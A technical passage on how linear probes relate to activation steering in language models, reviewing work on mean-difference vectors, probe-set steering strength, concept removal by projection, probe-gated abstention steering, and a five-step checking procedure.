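Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best steering vector for one objective. Their data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the desired behaviour and one without it. Let h₊ and h₋ be the representations of the two responses, and D = h₊ − h₋. They look for the vector v that brings h₋ + v as close as possible to h₊ on average, as measured by the squared distance. This average splits into two parts:

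E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − E[D]‖² + ‖E[D] − v‖²

The first part doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero when v = E[D], the mean difference. This vector is still optimal if the distance weights some coordinates more than others, so the result doesn't depend on the units of the representation.

The objective, however, depends only on the representations, not on how the network responds to them. If the two kinds of response also differ in formality, a vector that changes only the concept scores worse than the mean difference because it doesn't reproduce the difference in formality.

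The theorem therefore can't explain on its own why the mean difference steers behaviour well, but Im and Li's experiments support using it in practice. They steered Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours, including refusal and corrigibility, and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. The mean difference gave a higher probability for every behaviour, ranging from 62% to 88%, compared with 40% to 79% for a classifier's weights.

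Im and Li may have made the classifier's vector too short for a fair comparison. They set its length to the standard deviation of the representations along it, then multiplied it by at most 3. Li and colleagues had chosen a multiplier of 15 for vectors scaled in the same way, although they steered attention heads rather than whole layers. In Im and Li's illustration, the classifier's vector points in nearly the right direction but is much too short. Comparing vectors at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, avoids this problem.

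### Features that raise the score without changing the output

An accurate probe can steer poorly if its score depends on features that have little influence on the output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for such features. They replaced part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a model that approximates that part's output as a sum of a few features. This let them trace how much each feature contributes to a chosen number, which is usually the logit of the next token. In *concept-targeted attribution*, they used the probe score instead.

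They traced both numbers for the same texts and then removed features that contributed to only one of them, or to both. These are the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
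| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, Palit and colleagues could more than halve the probe score without changing the next token. They could also change the next token while leaving the score unaffected. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the features shared by the score and the next token mattered most. In the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features tied only to the truthfulness score didn't lower that score.

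The next token is a narrow test of whether a concept affects the output. After a harassment report that quotes an insult, a model might continue with "removed" whether or not it represents the insult as toxic. The features behind the toxicity score could still affect later tokens. Palit and colleagues also removed features rather than steering along the probe's direction. Their results make it plausible that a probe's direction contains features with little effect on the output, but don't measure how well that direction steers.

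Accurate detection also doesn't guarantee that steering will leave other concepts unchanged. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) evaluates several concepts together instead of one at a time. Its probes were nearly perfect and its scores for isolating single concepts were good, but steering towards one concept still changed others. According to the paper, the probe is a less likely cause than the featurisation method, which splits the representation into the features used for steering. If so, a more accurate probe would not have prevented the side effects.

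### Why accuracy can't rank steering directions

We can calculate the best linear probe from the representations alone, but the effect of steering also depends on the layers that follow. Let g be the gradient of the concept's log-odds with respect to h, and let G be the pullback Fisher metric. By the same argument as for FishBack, steering along G⁻¹g changes the concept most for a given small KL divergence. Neither the best probe nor the mean difference is guaranteed to point in this direction, since that depends on the network.

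In the noise example, the probe points along (1, −0.9) and the mean difference along (1, 0). Suppose displacements of equal length have equal side effects. If g is (1, 0), the mean difference is the best steering direction, and a displacement of the same length along the probe has 74% as much effect. If g is (1, −0.9), the probe is best, and the mean difference has 74% as much effect. Two networks with these different values of g can have identical representations up to this layer, in which case the probe's AUROC is 0.95 in both.

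This also reconciles Billa's results with Sadeghi and Becker's. Linear accessibility uses the output vectors, so it partly reflects how the network responds to h, although it leaves out the layers in between, while a trained probe's accuracy doesn't reflect that response at all. The mean difference doesn't use the network's response either, but the experiments suggest that it usually fits that response better than the probe does. A plausible reason is that networks learn to respond to differences between real texts, while the part of a probe that cancels noise often points towards combinations that rarely occur.

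For a concept with one-word answers, high linear accessibility at a layer is therefore a good reason to try steering there, and the mean difference is the natural direction to try first. High probe accuracy alone is not a good reason for either choice. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe's direction without checking how well it steers. With their original texts, the best probes for sentiment would have passed such a check, and those for truthfulness would have failed.

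## Probes used to set strength, remove concepts and decide when to steer

A probe can help with an intervention even when it doesn't supply the steering direction. Its probability estimate can set the steering strength, its direction can identify what to remove from a representation, and its score can determine which inputs to steer. These uses depend on the invariance assumption to very different degrees. A probe that sets the strength has to be accurate on representations produced by steering, whereas a probe that selects inputs only has to rank unmodified ones.

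### Setting the strength from the probe's estimate

Li and colleagues found their steering strength by trial and error. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, calculate it from a probe instead. RAPTOR is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, and its weights, scaled to length 1, are the steering direction v = β/‖β‖. Adding αv to a representation h raises the probe score by α‖β‖. The strength that brings the probe's estimate to a target probability p is therefore

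α = [log(p/(1 − p)) − (β·h + b)] / ‖β‖

Gao and colleagues set p to 0.9999 (log-odds of about 9.2) to steer towards a concept and to 0.0001 (about −9.2) to steer away from it. They apply the formula one layer at a time, with a separate probe for each layer, and skip any layer where the probe's estimate has already passed the target.

They steered towards and away from factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and positive sentiment. They report a 100% success rate in all eight settings, counting a final estimate of at least 0.9999 or at most 0.0001 as success. The formula guarantees this result because it solves for the strength that produces the target estimate, so a probe fitted to random labels would also reach 100%.

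In ordinary text, a high probe score is evidence of the concept because the concept is usually what makes the score high. Once we raise the score directly, it is high whether or not the concept has changed, so it is no longer evidence of the concept.

In the five-token model, the estimate from the probe with the mixed direction (1,1,0) can be quite different from the true concept probability, which it would equal if Park and colleagues' formula held everywhere. If we steer by adding the probe's weights until the estimate is 0.9999, the true probability is 0.98, which means odds of 50 to 1 instead of 9,999 to 1. If we use exact dual steering to reach the same estimate, the true probability is below 0.45.

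On real text, Gao and colleagues' probes for hate speech classified 74% to 79% of new examples correctly at the best layer of each of six models. An estimate of 0.9999 is much higher than this accuracy justifies for a typical text.

The strength also depends on the length of β, which has little to do with the concept when the training examples are linearly separable. The examples were separable in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset that Gao and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues choose the ridge penalty with the best validation accuracy, but halving the weights and the offset would leave accuracy unchanged while making the formula push about twice as far from a starting estimate near 0.5. In their experiments, the median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the setting, but the largest was 249.

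To test whether steering had changed the text, Gao and colleagues generated outputs from 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each, and had a language model rate them with the method hidden. The ratings cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method's output was valid. On a scale from 1 to 10, the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR, compared with 2.14 for another probing method whose strength was set by the same formula. Even with RAPTOR, the text expressed the sentiment only weakly, although the probes gave it a probability close to 1.

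In one printed example, steering towards hate speech had the opposite effect. Without steering, the model wrote a sentence about misinformation on social media. With steering, it wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

### Strong steering and the quality of the text

A target as extreme as 0.9999 also risks making the steering too strong to work. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small language models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model sorted the answers into those without the concept, those that expressed it and still answered the prompt, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600.

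As the strength increased, the share of answers without the concept fell steadily and the share of incoherent answers rose steadily. The success rate rose and then fell, averaging 11% to 23% across all the strengths tested, depending on the model and the type of vector. Half of the experiments used a linear probe's weights as the vector. That probe's score at the steered layer rises linearly with strength, so it keeps rising even after the success rate starts to fall.

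The useful range of strengths differed greatly between concepts, and it also depended on the model and the method. In two of the models, steering with a probe's weights required strengths about 20 times larger than steering with the mean difference. A strength that works for one vector is therefore a poor guide to what another vector needs.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) likewise reports that extreme steering strengths improve its measure of success, a difference between logits, while the text drifts in meaning. This is weaker evidence, because the paper gives no figures for the drift and its measure isn't a probe score.

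### Removing a concept by projection

Sometimes the aim is to delete a concept, for example so that a classifier can't use an author's gender. The simplest method subtracts the part of each representation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (β·h) β/‖β‖²

Every representation then has a probe score of zero. If the invariance assumption holds, all representations also have the same concept probability, so the concept is completely removed.

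Even so, projection can damage other features. In the earlier example with language and gender, a representation is c₁a₁ + c₂a₂, with a₁ = (1, 0) for language and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for gender, and the probe with weights (1, −0.75) returns exactly c₁. Take a French text with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. Projection turns its representation (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6a₂. The language value is now zero, but the gender value has risen from 0 to 0.6. For any text, projection adds 0.6c₁ to the gender value, which therefore still carries information about the language. Subtracting c₁a₁ would avoid this, but it requires knowing a₁ as well as the probe.

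Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a trained probe can use features unrelated to its concept even under conditions that seem ideal. In their setting, the concept and the main task (whatever the classifier is meant to predict) have separate coordinates, and a probe can classify every example correctly from the concept's coordinates alone. Using the task's coordinates therefore can't improve its accuracy. But a maximum-margin probe still gives them weight if they separate the positive from the negative examples among those closest to the boundary.

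An example with four points shows why. The first coordinate is the concept and the second is the task. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The probe (1, 0) classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are 1 unit from its boundary. The probe (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly, but every point is about 1.41 units from its boundary, so this is the maximum-margin probe. It gives the task as much weight as the concept, although the sign of the task coordinate matches the label for only half of the points.

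Two new texts at (2, 1) and (−2, 1) have the same task value and differ only in the concept. Projecting out (1, 1) moves them to (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). A task classifier that looks only at the sign of the second coordinate puts them in the same class before the projection but in different classes afterward, only because they differ in the concept we tried to remove.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem shows that further projections can't undo this kind of mixing. If the probe put no weight on the concept, the first projection would damage only the task features. The theorem also covers *iterative nullspace projection*, a standard method that fits a new probe after each projection and repeats until no probe can detect the concept. Each projection that removes a new direction shortens the representations, so enough of them can reduce every representation to zero.

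### What removal did to classifiers that ignored the concept

The proof assumes a fixed representation with separate coordinates and a maximum-margin probe. Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments, which used three sets of real texts and one artificial set:

| Texts | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences | Does one contradict the other? | Negation words |
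| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Artificial sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

They trained each task classifier only on texts with the same concept label, so that it had no reason to use the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier's behaviour unchanged. They then varied how often the task and concept labels matched in the data for the removal probes, from 50% upwards (50% means no correlation).

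With repeated projection, the classifier's accuracy on the artificial sentences fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and it fell sooner when the correlation was higher. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance whenever there was any correlation, and on both sets of tweets it fell below 60%.

Stopping early is the usual safeguard against this, but it can leave the classifier worse than before. Kumar and colleagues tested the classifier at the point where accuracy began to drop, using the artificial sentences with labels that matched 80% of the time. Changing only a sentence's length changed the classifier's estimated probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal.

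These results also undermine a common test of whether a network uses a concept. Researchers remove the concept by projection and take a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network relied on it. Kumar and colleagues observed such drops in classifiers that did not use the concept.

Training the network against a probe, so that the probe can no longer find the concept, reduced the classifier's dependence on negation words on the sentence pairs but didn't eliminate it. On the other three sets, it brought no significant reduction.

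Later work has answered part of this criticism. Sadeghi and Becker cite a method by Belrose and colleagues (2023) that removes the subspace used by linear classifiers in closed form, without fitting one probe after another. For a yes-or-no concept, making the average representations of the two classes equal is enough. Any linear probe then has the same average score on both classes. The logistic loss is convex, so the probe's average loss on each class can't be lower than the loss at that average score. No linear probe can therefore have a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

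This doesn't depend on a few examples near the boundary or require repeated projections. But removing the concept can still remove information the task needs. If 80% of the sentences with number words are long and 80% of those without are short, the presence of a number word predicts length with 80% accuracy. Any method that makes length unpredictable for a linear probe must also remove some of the information about number words.

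### Steering only the inputs that a probe flags

Gating uses a probe's score on the representation before any steering to decide whether to steer. The probe never has to score a steered representation, so the invariance assumption matters much less. The probe does have to rank ordinary inputs correctly, and we have to choose a sensible threshold.

Sadeghi and Becker tried this with 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, steering the models towards answering "I don't know". For each question they collected the model's preferred answer and five random samples. Their probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and separated questions where none of these six answers was correct from the others. They flagged a question if its score was above the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions, so the probe's probabilities didn't need to be calibrated.

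An error counted as uncertain or confident only if all six answers were wrong. It was uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated the model's preferred answer, and confident if at least four did. The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point change in how often the model abstained. All the steering used the mean difference.

| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, steering every question | +44 | +30 | +18 |
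| Confident errors, steering every question | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, steering every question | +7 | +3 | +0.8 |
| Correct answers, steering only flagged questions | +2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Share of the gain on uncertain errors that remained with gating | 65% | 84% | 95% |

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that gating should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and at least halve the loss of correct answers. Gating met both conditions only in Qwen. In LLaMA, it kept less than 80% of the gain. In Gemma, there was little loss to reduce, since the model lost five correct answers out of 644 without gating and four with it.

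A simpler gate that flagged questions by the entropy of the model's first answer token did about as well. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. This gate met both conditions in LLaMA but failed in the other two models.

Steering every question more weakly would also spare correct answers, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the two approaches at the same loss of correct answers. Gating with the probe raised abstention on uncertain errors more than weaker steering did in all three models, but by a wide margin only in Qwen. The increases were 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

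The probe may have learned something narrower than whether the model knows the answer. The model already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so the training data mostly contrasted abstentions with correct answers. The probe flagged confident errors 21 to 32 percentage points less often than uncertain ones, although confident errors are more likely to mislead a user.

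Gating can also fail on new kinds of input. Sadeghi and Becker fitted and tested their probe on different questions from the same dataset, but Mishra and colleagues' probes ranked answers much worse when the dataset changed. In a long conversation, even an unmodified representation may be unusual, because the model computes it from text that earlier steering helped produce.

### Predicting whether steering will succeed

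Probes can also be used to predict from the first few tokens whether a steered answer will succeed. Fan and colleagues trained linear probes on single hidden states to predict which of their three groups an answer would fall into. Unlike a gate, these probes read representations that steering has already changed. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages a score for each group so that common outcomes don't dominate. On 30 concepts absent from the training data, macro-F1 fell by about 9 to 13 points out of 100.

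Their own predictor, SteerBoost, compares the hidden states with and without steering at several layers and tokens, and feeds the differences to an ensemble of decision trees. It also lost 3 to 12 points on new concepts. A version that used only geometric features, such as how far the steered state has moved and how closely the movement follows the steering vector, lost 2 to 4 points. These features apply to any concept, whereas a probe on a single state can learn patterns specific to particular concepts.

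SteerBoost sets the strength by trying candidates in order of predicted success. Fan and colleagues generated answers for up to 20 strengths and stopped when the judge accepted one. For mean-difference steering, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens.

### A checking procedure

Before relying on a probe in an intervention, we can make five checks. None of them is enough alone.

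1. Plot the concept probability against the probe score along the steering path, with unsteered examples in the same plot, as Park and colleagues did. A gap between the two at equal scores rules out the invariance assumption. The plot can miss gaps away from the tested paths and changes in unrelated outputs such as "friend". For a concept without pairs, we have to replace the concept probability with the share of outputs that express the concept.

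2. Test the probe and the intervention on texts that break the usual correlations, such as sentences with negation words that contradict nothing. Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier's accuracy on these texts with that of a classifier trained without the correlation. If the two are 60% and 80%, their *spuriousness score* is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25, where zero means no sign of dependence. This test can find only correlations that someone has thought of and labelled.

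3. Compare candidate directions at an equal side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker did. If we match the directions on neutral text, we can miss differences in how much they disrupt a particular task.

4. Include a random direction with the same side effect. In the PopQA tests, steering towards "unknown" corrected 3% of the errors in Gemma for which at least one sample had been right. This might look like a small benefit, but a random direction corrected 9%. With only 35 such questions, neither figure is precise, and several random directions would be better than one. A direction can also beat all of them and still carry an unrelated feature, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions has very little of either the concept or that feature.

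5. Judge success by the outputs. The judge should see steered and unsteered answers without knowing which is which. On the 10-point scale for overall steering success in Gao and colleagues' evaluation, unsteered text already scored 5.61 and RAPTOR scored 6.05, so the second figure would mean little without the first. Incoherent answers should count as failures, since leaving them out hides a side effect. Even a careful judge will miss changes that nobody asked about, such as the side effects that Ong and colleagues found by scoring every answer on dozens of other behaviours.
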